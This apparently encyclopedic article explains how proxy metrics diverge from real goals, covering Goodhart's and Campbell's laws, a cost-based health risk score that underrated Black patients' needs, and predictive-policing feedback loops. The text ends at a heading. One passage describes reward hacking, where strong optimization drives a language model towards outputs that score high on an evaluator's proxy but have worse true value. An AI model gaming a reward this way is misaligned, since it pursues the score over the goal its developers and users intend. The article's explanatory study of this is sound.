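# Proxy metrics diverging from real goals in deployed AI systems

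## Proxies, goals and what it means for them to diverge

A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that people use in place of an outcome they want but cannot easily observe. Software that predicts, ranks or decides needs numbers, so almost any deployed AI system contains at least one proxy. Health-care software has used a patient's costs in place of medical need, video sites have used hours watched in place of viewers' satisfaction, and police software has used arrests in place of crime. These substitutions often work, but sometimes the number improves while the outcome stays the same or gets worse. This failure has a long history outside computing.

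Suppose a town council funds a library because it wants residents to read. Reading is the goal, written G in formulas. The council can't watch people read at home, so it counts loans, and the loan count is the proxy, M. Suppose the library then buys software to guess which new titles residents will read. The software learns from old records to predict how often residents will borrow each title. The recorded quantity that a prediction model learns to predict is its label, so here the loan count is both a label and a proxy. Optimization pressure is how strongly a system, or the people it scores, select or act to raise the proxy. There is almost no pressure on a loan count that only appears in an annual report nobody reads. There is much more when software chooses every purchase by predicted loans, and more still when the council ties branch budgets to loans, because staff then also have a reason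 to raise the count. The proxy and the goal diverge when the gap between them grows so large that doing better on loans no longer means more reading.

The council could try to measure reading itself with diaries or home interviews, but that would be expensive, the results would come in a year late, and some residents would overstate how much they read. *Building less-flawed metrics* says that an ideal metric would offer free, understandable, fair, incorruptible and immediate insight, but that real ones are often expensive, confusing, biased and out of date. Some goals are also slow to observe. The effect of a long investigative article on how readers understand an issue may take years to appear, while a click is recorded within a second. Other goals are states of mind that no instrument records. *Social Data*, a review of research on data from online platforms, gives the example of researchers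 inferring a search engine's effectiveness from how often users click on its results. The review notes that such measures may lack construct validity, meaning that they fail to capture the concept they are supposed to measure, and that two measures of the same thing, such as user satisfaction, can disagree.

*Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) points out that the standard definition of a learning program requires a well-defined quantitative measure of performance. A training procedure therefore needs a number even for a goal like "get the town reading", which a person can work towards without one.

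### Four places where a proxy enters

The label is the first place a proxy can diverge from the goal. Thomas and Uminsky describe a case from Mullainathan and Obermeyer's 2017 work, in which a model searched medical records for predictors of stroke and found accidental injury, a benign breast lump and colonoscopy among the strongest. None of these makes sense as a cause of stroke. The records contained billing codes rather than strokes themselves, and a patient gets a code only by having access to a doctor, going to one and getting the right tests. The model had largely learned to find people who use a lot of health care.

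A proxy can also be the objective that a ranking system maximizes. The library's website might order its catalogue by expected loans, much as YouTube came to order videos by expected watch time. The software then does the searching, and it can compare far more options than any librarian could.

A proxy can also trigger a decision about a person. If the library cancels the card of anyone with no loans in twelve months, a pensioner who reads in the building every morning but borrows nothing loses hers. Thomas and Uminsky cite American teachers who lost their jobs over students' test scores, and they describe one way this can happen. Teachers elsewhere falsify students' scores upwards, then an honest teacher takes over the class. The scores fall back to normal, and the drop counts against the honest teacher.

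Finally, managers judge products and staff by metrics. The American bank Wells Fargo used cross-selling (selling more products to existing customers) to measure long-term customer relationships, and under heavy pressure its employees opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts. No AI was involved, but technology companies use page views and click-through rates in the same way to guide product decisions.

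Where a proxy is used largely determines who or what affects its value. Training a model on a label does not change the existing records, but a ranking system changes what people see, and so changes the next batch of records. People subject to a trigger may adapt to it if they know it exists, and employees measured by a manager's metric nearly always know about it.

### Goodhart, Campbell and the popular wording

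The best-known name for this failure, Goodhart's law, comes from central banking. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so they tried to steer the money supply, which they hoped they could control. Each bank tended to pick the measure of money that had so far moved most steadily with nominal incomes, and hence with inflation. In 1972 L. D. Price judged British equations relating money to incomes accurate enough to be "a useful guide for monetary policy". Hacche, in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, revisited that conclusion in the light of newer experience. The British economist Charles Goodhart examined the same period in a 1975 paper. In its reprint in *Problems of Monetary Management*, Goodhart (1984) called the experience of the system that Britain had adopted in 1971 "troublesome and at times unhappy".

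By 1975 many of the relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the property crash could explain some of this, but Goodhart noticed that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year he remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by those who want to use it for control. In his later account, which a blog reposted as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), he says he meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line" and had only limited observation behind it. He relates it to the Lucas critique, the argument in economics that past relationships mislead because a change of policy changes the behaviour of the people it governs. He adds, as the critique does not, that authorities that have set a target like to show that they have met it, and may change their own conduct or overlook manipulation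 by others.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on the evaluation of social programmes, independently reached a similar idea, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) grant in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* that he arguably has precedence. In a 1976 paper, reprinted as Campbell (2011), he argued that the more people use a social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. He counted these as two laws. Where police departments were judged by clearance rates, the share of crimes solved, officers could corrupt the indicator by failing to record complaints. They could also corrupt justice itself by offering a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to more unsolved burglaries, some of which he probably had not committed. Campbell called his evidence "predominantly anecdotal".

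The best-known version of Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an essay on the audit of British universities. She was following Hoskin's *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* (1996), which contains the phrase "every measure which becomes a target".

These are three different claims. Goodhart's is that a statistical relationship tends to break down when people use it for control, even if nobody cheats. Campbell's is that the more a number is used in decisions, the more it and the work behind it are corrupted. *Goodhart’s and Campbell’s Law are different*, a short note by alexwlchan, makes much the same distinction and quotes Cat Hicks's suspicion that people in the technology industry who cite Goodhart mostly mean Campbell. The popular wording is the easiest of the three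 to remember, but it is the hardest to defend because it drops Goodhart's "tend" and Campbell's "the more", which turns a matter of degree into an absolute rule.

### Wrong from the start, or broken by optimization

All three formulations begin with a measure that used to work. The billing codes in the stroke study were never an accurate record of who had strokes, so it took no pressure on them for the model to go wrong. A proxy can therefore be wrong from the start or become wrong when it is optimized. Invented figures for three branches of the library show both cases.

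| Branch and period | Loans (M) | Hours of reading (G) | Hours per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, before budgets depend on loans | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2.0 |
| West, before budgets depend on loans | 500 | 1,000 | 2.0 |
| South, before budgets depend on loans | 400 | 2,000 | 5.0 |
| North, after budgets depend on loans | 2,500 | 1,800 | 0.7 |

The loan count compares North and West accurately, because North has twice as many loans and its residents read twice as much. But it understates reading at South, where homes are crowded and people read in the building. A council that ranked the branches by loans would put South last, though its residents read as much as North's and twice as much as West's. The ranking would be wrong even though nobody has tried to raise the count.

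Then the council ties budgets to loans. North cuts its loan period from four weeks to one and records each renewal as a new loan. Loans rise by 150 percent, but reading falls by 10 percent because some residents tire of renewing and give up. The loan count was a good measure of reading at North until the budget rule took effect.

The two faults call for different repairs. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) distinguishes specifying metrics closer to the true goal from preventing the distortion caused by using them. Counting reading-room visits would fix the fault at South but not the one at North, where the council has to change the counting rule or lower the stakes. The faults also differ in when they could have been found. A careful audit before the budget rule came in, comparing loans with a survey of actual reading, would have revealed South's error but no problem at North.

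Campbell's paper gives real examples of the North kind. He thought achievement tests might well be valuable indicators "under conditions of normal teaching aimed at general competence", but that they lose this value once the scores become the goal of the teaching. In an experiment in Texarkana, private contractors who were paid for raising pupils' scores taught the answers to specific items on the final test. Soviet planners had several usable measures of a factory's output until they made them official goals. A nail factory made its largest nails when the goal was set by weight, and its smallest when it was set by number of items.

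The border is less sharp than the table makes it look. A survey of language-model training, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), defines a reward as misspecified when it fails to rank options in the same order as the true objective. West and South fit this definition because M(West) > M(South) but G(West) < G(South). The survey defines reward hacking as optimization that shifts a system towards outputs with a high proxy score but a worse true value. Early in training, the proxy score and the true value rise together. Strong optimization then pushes the model towards unusual outputs that the evaluator's training data hardly covered, where the proxy is no longer reliable. Arguably, the proxy was wrong about those outputs from the start, but nobody had encountered them yet. The same is true of North, since one-week loans with counted renewals would have misled the council on the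 first day if any branch had tried them. The practical difference is whether the errors occur in cases the system already encounters, where comparing the proxy with the goal can reveal them, or in cases that arise only through optimization.

A good correlation between a proxy and its target in past data is weak evidence that optimizing the proxy will improve the target. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) shows formally that even if a proxy M correlates positively with the target in some reference population, the policy with the highest expected M need not have the highest expected target value. A proxy therefore needs testing under the optimization pressure it will face. According to the paper, not every proxy becomes harmful, and stronger optimization does not always reduce performance on the target.

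How much pressure a proxy can bear depends on the shape of its errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) expresses pressure as a cut-off: keep only the options with M ≥ q, then raise q. The quantity to watch is E[G | M ≥ q], the average value of the goal among the options that remain. Drawing on earlier results for several families of distributions, the paper reports that the outcome turns on how common extreme errors are compared with extreme values of G. Where extreme values of G are the more common, raising q keeps helping. As extreme errors become more common, the correlation between M and G among the remaining options sinks towards zero and further selection achieves nothing. With still heavier errors the correlation turns negative, and E[G | M ≥ q] falls as q rises. A library that buys only titles with the very highest predicted loans does well if eager readers account for those figures.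 It does badly if the top of the list is full of books that schools assign and pupils don't finish. (Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms by which optimization breaks a proxy, of which selection on error is one.)

### Thomas and Uminsky's argument about AI

Thomas and Uminsky, both at the University of San Francisco, apply the popular wording of Goodhart's law to machine learning in general. Training a neural network means finding parameters θ that reduce a cost function J(θ), which typically includes a performance measure over the training data, so in deep learning a measure is the target by definition. If measures stop being good once they become targets, the problem is built into the method. Thomas and Uminsky argue that AI worsens the existing risks of metrics because it optimizes so efficiently. They add that people game metrics, that metrics encourage short-term thinking,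 and that technology companies collect many of theirs in environments built to be addictive. In an earlier version of the argument, *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI* (2019), Thomas says that she does not oppose metrics but is alarmed at the harm caused when people overemphasize them.

Thomas and Uminsky give good evidence that metrics fail under pressure. English hospitals in the 2000s faced targets for emergency waiting times. Some cancelled scheduled operations to free staff for the emergency room, kept patients queueing in ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and called them beds. Official figures showed 90 percent of patients being seen within four hours, but only 69 percent of patients surveyed said they had been. Because this case and the Wells Fargo one are about hospital staff and bank clerks, neither shows whether AI makes the problem worse. Thomas and Uminsky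 support that claim more with argument than with measurement.

The step from cost functions to Goodhart's law is also too quick. Fitting a model changes its parameters but not the label it is trained to predict. The billing codes in the stroke study were a poor record of strokes from the beginning. They did not get worse because a model learned to predict them, and a model that predicted them perfectly would have been no better a guide to strokes than the codes themselves. The pressure Goodhart's law describes arises when a system's output affects the world, by determining what people watch or who gets a letter, and people respond. The argument is much stronger in those cases, and Thomas and Uminsky say this mix of human and algorithmic behaviour interests them most.

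As remedies, they propose using a slate of metrics, combining the numbers with qualitative accounts, and involving the people a system will affect. They argue that several metrics are harder to game at once than one, and cite the law firm Clifford Chance, which replaced billable hours with seven criteria for bonuses. Campbell had assumed in 1976 that multiple imperfect indicators would help, though he noted that Ridgeway had doubted it in 1956.

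## Health-care cost in place of medical need

American hospitals and insurers run high-risk care management programmes for people with several serious long-term illnesses. Patients who join get specially trained nurses, extra appointments with a primary care doctor and help coordinating treatment. These services are meant to prevent crises such as diabetic emergencies. They are expensive, so a hospital can offer places to only a few patients. Many hospitals choose them with commercial software that gives every patient a risk score. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

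In 2019 Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used of these tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. Unlike most outside researchers, they had access to the software's inputs, its scores, the label it was trained to predict and the patients' later health records. Their data came from one large academic hospital and covered 2013 to 2015.

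At that hospital, a score above the 97th percentile automatically put a patient forward for the programme. A score above the 55th percentile sent the case to the patient's primary care doctor, who received some background data and decided whether the programme would help. The software used the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, but not race. From these it predicted the patient's total medical spending in the coming year. The hospital's goal G was to find the patients with the greatest need for care, and it ranked them by the proxy M, predicted cost.

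Cost was a reasonable first choice because sicker people generally cost more and one of the programme's aims was to save money. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician and the study's lead author, said in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* that cost is appealing because it sums up many health needs in one number, is already in many data sets, and needs no cleaning.

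The study did not name the product. KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019) summarises a Washington Post report that identified the seller as Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. On 25 October 2019 two New York regulators wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive, telling the company to show that an Optum product called Impact Pro did not discriminate or to stop using it. UnitedHealth's reply, which appears in the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019), is the best confirmation that Impact Pro was the product studied. The company said the researchers had validated that Impact Pro's cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". US senator Ron Wyden also named Optum as the developer in *Wyden Statement at Finance Committee Hearing on AI in Health Care* (2024).

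### Equal scores, unequal illness

The main sample contained 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. Black patients were much sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions against 1.2 for White patients. But their average scores were only slightly higher (the 52nd percentile against the 50th), as were their average costs ($8,442 a year against $7,540), so comparing those two averages alone would not have suggested a problem.

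Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where patients qualified automatically for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Laboratory results and blood-pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. The gap in the standard blood test for diabetes was 0.6 percentage points, which earlier research associates with a 30 percent difference in death rates.

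Black patients needed more care than white patients with the same score because they had received less care for the same level of illness. They cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The difference was still $1,144 when the researchers held the specific illnesses constant. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of coverage can't explain the gap. The paper suggests that poorer patients find it harder to get transport or time off work, and that the doctor-patient relationship also matters. In one trial that randomly assigned Black patients to doctors, the patients took up more preventive care when the doctor was Black.

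To see how much this affected access to the programme, the researchers simulated a fairer cut-off. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, and stopped when the next pair was equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the Black share of patients above it rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Because the swaps relied on how healthy patients turned out to be, which is unknown when scores are assigned, the 46.5 percent shows how far the ranking was off and does not predict what a better model would achieve.

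### Why a check on cost could not find the error

Auditors usually test a risk score for calibration, which is how closely its predictions match actual outcomes at each level of the score. To test for racial bias, they compare the average outcomes of Black and White patients with the same score. The software passed this test when the outcome was cost. At the median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5 percent of scores, they averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

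The software passed this test and still ranked patients badly. Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose each chronic condition adds *a* dollars to a patient's yearly cost, and a Black patient costs *d* dollars less than an equally ill White patient. A White patient with *H* conditions then costs *aH*, and a Black patient with *H* conditions costs *aH* − *d*. If a perfect cost model gives a Black and a White patient the same score, the Black patient must have *d/a* more conditions. With invented values of $2,000 for *a* and $1,800 for *d*, a predicted cost of $8,000 corresponds to a White patient with 4 conditions and a Black patient with 4.9. Making the cost predictions more accurate does not change *d/a*.

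Obermeyer and colleagues call this fault label choice bias. They define it as the difference between the predictions of a model trained on the recorded label and an ideal prediction of what people actually want to know. A calibration check on cost compares the model with its own label, so it cannot show that the label is the wrong one. The check has to use a separate measure of the goal, such as illness. The industry's own evaluations did not do this. The Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used tools, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost.

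UnitedHealth's defence of Impact Pro was therefore true, but it did not address whether cost was a good measure of medical need. Cost was the wrong proxy from the start, as was the loan count at the library's South branch.

### Changing the label

The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's data, using the same method and leaving out race. The models differed only in the label. The first learned to predict total cost, the second avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The researchers used two-thirds of the data for training and the rest for testing. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

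| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The paper stresses that all three models predicted all three outcomes reasonably well, while the Black share of the top group was nearly twice as high with the model trained on chronic conditions as with the one trained on total cost. But the chronic-conditions model captured about 40 percent more chronic illness and about a quarter less spending than the total-cost model, so a hospital that switches labels gives up some ability to identify high-cost patients.

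Total cost looks like a poor proxy even if the programme exists to save money, and the avoidable-cost model is the best evidence of this. According to the paper, these programmes prevent emergencies but increase spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital that cared only about its budget would therefore want to enrol the patients whose emergencies it could prevent. The model trained on avoidable cost identified more of that avoidable spending than the total-cost model did, and its top group was 21.0 percent Black.

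The software referred every patient above the 55th percentile to doctors, but this human check did little to correct the ranking that the wrong label had produced. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulated random draw of patients with the same scores. The paper reports a P value of 0.83 for this difference, which may well be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have raised the share to 26.9 percent, and choosing them by predicted health regardless of score would have raised it to 29.2 percent. Enrolment depended on administrative matters, such as where a patient's doctor practised, as well as on doctors' judgement.

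After finishing the analysis, the team contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on its own national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients in those data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The team and the manufacturer then kept the predictors and training process and changed only the label, to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758 conditions.

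The paper describes a plan to include such improvements in a later version of the product. How far they spread is unclear. In his Senate testimony, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) said that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied "remain in use today", but he did not give a number or say whether Impact Pro was among them.

### How good is the new label?

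A count of chronic conditions, like the billing codes in the stroke study, depends on who gets to see a doctor. The Black patients in the sample were sicker but had fewer outpatient visits, 4.31 a year against 4.94, so they had fewer chances for a routine diagnosis. If doctors missed more illness among them, the real gap at the 97th percentile was wider than the recorded 4.8 conditions against 3.8, and a model trained on the counts would repeat part of the old error. Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, list documented diagnosis as itself a proxy for disease. They warn that a label people read as a lack of illness may instead reflect a lack of testing.

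This also affects how far the 84 percent reduction in bias can be trusted. The team used chronic conditions to measure the remaining bias, and the new label was partly a prediction of health. If that prediction also used chronic conditions, as in the hospital experiment, the team tested the model against nearly the same thing it was trained to predict. Blood tests would be a more independent check, but results exist only for patients whose doctors ordered them.

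Medical need can also differ from benefit. A hospital should want to know how much better a patient would do inside the programme than outside it. For a patient with characteristics X, this is E[Y₁ − Y₀ | X], where Y₁ is the patient's health with the programme and Y₀ is the same patient's health without it. Nobody observes both. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that health systems get round it by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. That assumption could easily be wrong for some patients. A person with six well-managed conditions may gain less from a nurse's calls than a person with two that nobody is managing. A hospital could find out by offering places at random to some of the eligible patients and comparing their results with those of the rest. Without such a trial, a count of chronic conditions is still only a proxy for benefit, though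 a closer one than cost.

The label experiment and the analysis of doctors' choices also rely on data from a single hospital. The national replication confirmed the gap in illness at equal scores, but the manufacturer ran it and included only people with commercial insurance. In his testimony, Obermeyer argues that the same fault must affect poorer, rural and less-educated patients, because they too get less care than they need. The reasoning is sound, but the 2019 study measured only the difference between Black and White patients. The evidence that total cost was a bad label is much stronger than the evidence for any particular replacement.

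### When more predictors make things worse

Many hospitals have good cost records but no better label for medical need. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that when the label is biased, giving a model every available predictor can make it worse, even if the extra predictors seem harmless. Their main example is arrest records, but they also apply the result to the health data.

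Let G be a patient's true need and M the recorded cost. A simple model predicts cost from some predictors X, and a complex one adds further predictors Z. Write M̂ for the complex model's prediction. Their theorem gives the change in the mean squared error on need when Z comes in:

E[Var(M | X)] − E[Var(M | X, Z)] − 2E[Cov(M̂, G | X)]

The first two terms together are the improvement in predicting cost, which is never negative. This improvement counts as a penalty here because it measures how far Z moves the predictions. The last term is the credit for moving the predictions towards true need. Adding Z helps only if the credit exceeds the penalty, so a predictor that is very informative about cost must also be fairly informative about need.

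In a simple example, two patients have identical diagnoses and an equal need of 10, on a scale that puts cost and need in the same units. The first lives near a good clinic and will cost 12, and the second does not and will cost 8. A model that uses only their diagnoses predicts 10 for both, which equals their need. Past spending indicates who uses the clinic, so a model that includes it predicts 12 and 8, which matches each patient's cost but is off by 2 on each patient's need. The formula gives the rise in mean squared error on need as 4 − 0 − 0 = 4. If the first patient's need were 11 and the second's were 9, the two models would predict need equally well. If the first patient's need exceeded the second's by more than that, including past spending would improve the predictions.

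A corollary gives a simpler rule for models that are linear in a single added predictor. If, among patients with the same X, the predictor rises with cost but is unrelated to need or falls as need rises, the model will do better without it. The harm comes from systematic error in the label. If cost differed from need only by independent random noise, adding predictors would generally still help.

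To test this on health care, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a synthetic version of the hospital data, which the 2019 team had released to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models on the same biased label, future cost. The complex model used 150 predictors, and the simple one used 128, leaving out past spending and demographic details. They counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. At every programme size they tried, the simple model selected more of these high-need patients and more Black patients.

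A hospital could therefore improve its selection without collecting any new data. However, the experiment did not test Impact Pro directly, because the complex model included race and Optum's software did not. It also removed race, sex, age and past spending all at once, so it can't show which of them made selection worse. The rule also requires someone to judge how a predictor relates to true need, which the hospital has not recorded. The paper recommends measuring need directly for a small group of patients where possible, and otherwise testing the choice of predictors under a range of plausible assumptions.

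### Finding biased labels, and the rules on disclosure

Researchers have since tried to detect bad labels before anyone builds a product on them. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) observe that a model can be equally accurate for two groups while selecting quite different kinds of patient from each. Their method, AEquity, trains a small neural network to compress and reconstruct the records of patients in one group who share a label. It estimates how many patients the network needs to learn the group by tracking how the reconstruction error falls as patients are added. If the network needs clearly different numbers for high-risk Black patients and high-risk White patients, the label probably picks out different kinds of patient in each group.

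They tested it on the health-cost case with 1,024 patients, about 3 percent of the available data. For patients at high risk by total cost, the estimates for the two races differed by 0.47 on a base-2 logarithmic scale, so one group needed about 1.4 times as many patients as the other. Avoidable cost also produced a significant difference, but chronic conditions did not (95 percent confidence interval −0.04 to 0.16).

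This method can give an early warning with little effort and only a small sample. But the researchers already knew which label was at fault here, and the method can only be used to choose among labels that somebody has thought of. It also relies on patients' records. If doctors miss an illness more often in one group, that group may be sicker than another whose records look the same.

Obermeyer proposed to the Senate that public health programmes pay for a tool only if its developer states exactly which variable it predicts. The tool's accuracy would then be measured on an independent data set, both overall and for protected groups. Developers could no longer advertise a tool that predicts cost as predicting "health needs", which he says many do. Buyers would not have to see the code. He discloses that he co-founded Dandelion Health, a company that offers such evaluations for free. Adebamowo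 and colleagues want a similar question asked earlier, and supply ten prompts that ethics committees and journal editors can use to make researchers justify their targets, proxies and labels.

Federal rules, by contrast, loosened in 2026. On 28 October, the office that certifies electronic health-record software published a final rule, HTI-5, which takes effect on 28 December. According to the National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026), it removes requirements on risk management for decision-support tools and on "source attributes", the background information that comes with such a tool. A buyer might have used that information to learn that a risk score actually predicted cost. Customer contracts and nondiscrimination laws may still bind developers.

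One of those laws, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, has also become narrower. It forbids racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a final rule under which the federal health department no longer uses disparate impact, meaning unequal effects without proof of intent, to establish such discrimination. Optum's software did not use race as an input, and the 2019 study treated the bias as inadvertent, so a federal complaint about the software would probably have had to rely on disparate impact.

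## Arrests in place of crime

Police departments and courts use software to forecast crime, but nobody has a complete record of crime to train it on. The offences that people commit are the quantity of interest, G. Victims and witnesses report only some of them to police, who make arrests in some of the reported cases, and courts convict some of the people arrested. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) cites a national survey in which victims had reported about two in five violent crimes in 2019. The paper also found that about half of reported assaults led to an arrest. At those rates, 100 assaults would result in roughly 40 reports and 20 arrests. Police records also include some crimes that officers discover themselves, such as drug offences.

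Forecasting tools use different parts of this record. Place-based tools predict where crime will happen and are trained mostly on crime reports. The best known is PredPol, an American product renamed Geolitica in 2021. Recidivism scores such as COMPAS estimate how likely a person is to reoffend and are trained on arrests. Chicago's police also used arrest data to compile a "heat list" of about 400 people whom they expected to be involved in violent crime. A conviction is better evidence than an arrest that a particular person committed a crime, but none of these tools predicts convictions.

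### How patrols shape the records

In a feedback loop, a system's decisions shape the data it later learns from. Suppose districts A and B have the same amount of crime, but by chance the police have recorded 11 crimes in A and 10 in B. The department has one patrol and sends it each day to the district with more recorded crime. On the first day the patrol goes to A and records one crime, which makes the count 12 to 10. No one is in B to record crime there, so A's lead grows and the patrol returns to A each day. If it records one crime per day, the count after 30 days is 41 to 10, and A's share of recorded crime has risen from 52 to 80 percent. A police chief who checked the daily forecast that A would have more crime against these records would think it had been right every day.

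Reports from residents slow this down. If people in each district also report one crime a day, the count after 30 days is 71 to 40, and A's share is 64 percent.

Few departments would send every patrol to one district because of a single extra crime. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies a milder rule, under which each district's chance of a patrol equals its share of recorded crime. The model is an urn with one ball for every recorded crime, red for district A and black for district B. Each day someone draws a ball at random and puts it back, and the patrol goes to the district with that colour. The patrol finds a crime with probability λ_A in A or λ_B in B, and if it does, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

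When the two crime rates are equal, A's share of the balls settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution whose parameters are the two starting counts. For counts of 11 and 10, this distribution has a mean of 52 percent and a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. A could easily end up with 40 or 65 percent of the patrols permanently, and the police would never learn that the districts have the same crime rate.

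Unequal rates have a more extreme effect. If A's current share of the balls is x, its expected share of the new balls is

xλ_A / (xλ_A + (1 − x)λ_B)

Whenever λ_A is larger than λ_B, this is more than x, so A's share tends towards 100 percent. With crime rates of 11 percent in A and 10 percent in B, the urn sends every patrol to A in the long run, although a fair split would be about 52 to 48.

That long run can be extremely long. A rough calculation that ignores chance shows B's count growing in proportion to A's count raised to the power λ_B/λ_A, which here is 10/11. If both districts start with ten records, A needs about 20,000 before it has twice as many as B. The gap grows much faster when the rates differ more and the software stops using old records, as PredPol does. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland districts with 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, using an urn in which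 each ball had a 1 percent chance of disappearing every round. Eventually all patrols went to the first district, although its crime rate justified only 56.7 percent of them.

The mix of discovered and reported crimes also matters. Let x* be the long-run share of patrols for the district with less crime, and λ* its share of true crime. The model gives

x* = (1 + κ)/2 − √(((1 + κ)/2)² − λ*κ)

where κ is the weighted rate of reported crime in both districts together, divided by the weighted difference between their rates of discovered crime. With rates of 10 and 11 percent and equal weight on both kinds of record, κ is 21 and λ* is 0.476, so x* = 11 − √111 = 0.464. The lower-crime district gets 46.4 percent of the patrols when it should get 47.6 percent. Ensign and colleagues stress that reported crime cannot remove the error completely, but in this example it removes nearly all of it. The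 result assumes that residents report crime at the true rate in both districts.

They propose discarding some of the crimes that patrols discover. If patrols go to A 90 percent of the time, the department ignores 90 percent of the crimes they discover in A and 10 percent of those they discover in B. If A and B have the same crime rate λ, the records gain 0.9 × λ × 0.1 from A and 0.1 × λ × 0.9 from B, which are equal. The department keeps reported crimes in the data. It can filter the data before they reach the software, so it doesn't need access to the vendor's code. In 300 simulated years with PredPol's algorithm, the uncorrected forecasts fluctuated wildly from run to run, while the corrected ones stayed around the right share.

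The correction requires a department to know which crimes its patrols discovered, and records do not always show this. The reports that police in Plainfield, New Jersey, released for an audit of Geolitica's predictions did not indicate whether an officer or a member of the public had reported each incident. Ensign and colleagues also warn that the correction may fail if the rates at which patrols discover crime or residents report it do not reflect the true crime rates.

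### Drug crime in Oakland

PredPol's published algorithm borrows from models of earthquake aftershocks. It divides a city into small boxes and predicts the crime rate in box *n* at time *t* as

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μₙ is the box's long-term background rate, and each tᵢ is the time of an earlier recorded crime in it. Each recorded crime raises the predicted rate by an amount that then fades, and θ and ω determine the size of the increase and how quickly it fades. The formula has no term for race or income, but a crime can affect the prediction only if it is recorded.

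Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested PredPol's algorithm on drug crime in *To predict and serve?* (2016), which the AI Incident Database reproduces. To estimate drug use without relying on police data, they combined a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched Oakland's demographics. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but in the police data, two largely non-white and low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city. Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm on the police records for 2011 and found that it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal.

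To test for feedback, the researchers then added 20 percent to the recorded crime wherever the algorithm sent police. Its forecasts became steadily more concentrated on the places it had already chosen. Because the researchers chose the 20 percent themselves, the simulation shows what happens if patrols find extra crime but is not evidence that they do.

PredPol did not predict drug crime, and its defenders say that it used crimes reported by the public. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) argue in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* that most place-based tools rely on offences such as burglary and robbery, so any feedback would send police to places where residents are already calling for help. Lum replies in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data also included incidents without an arrest and were much like PredPol's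 own. She and Isaac chose drug crime because they could check the records against a health survey. She adds that reports from the public can be skewed too, since some neighbourhoods call the police more readily than others.

Lum is right that reported crime is still a proxy. But patrols influence whether officers find drugs much more than whether householders report burglaries, and the feedback loop depends on that influence. So the Oakland study, though good evidence about drug records, is weak evidence about burglary forecasts.

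### The Los Angeles trial

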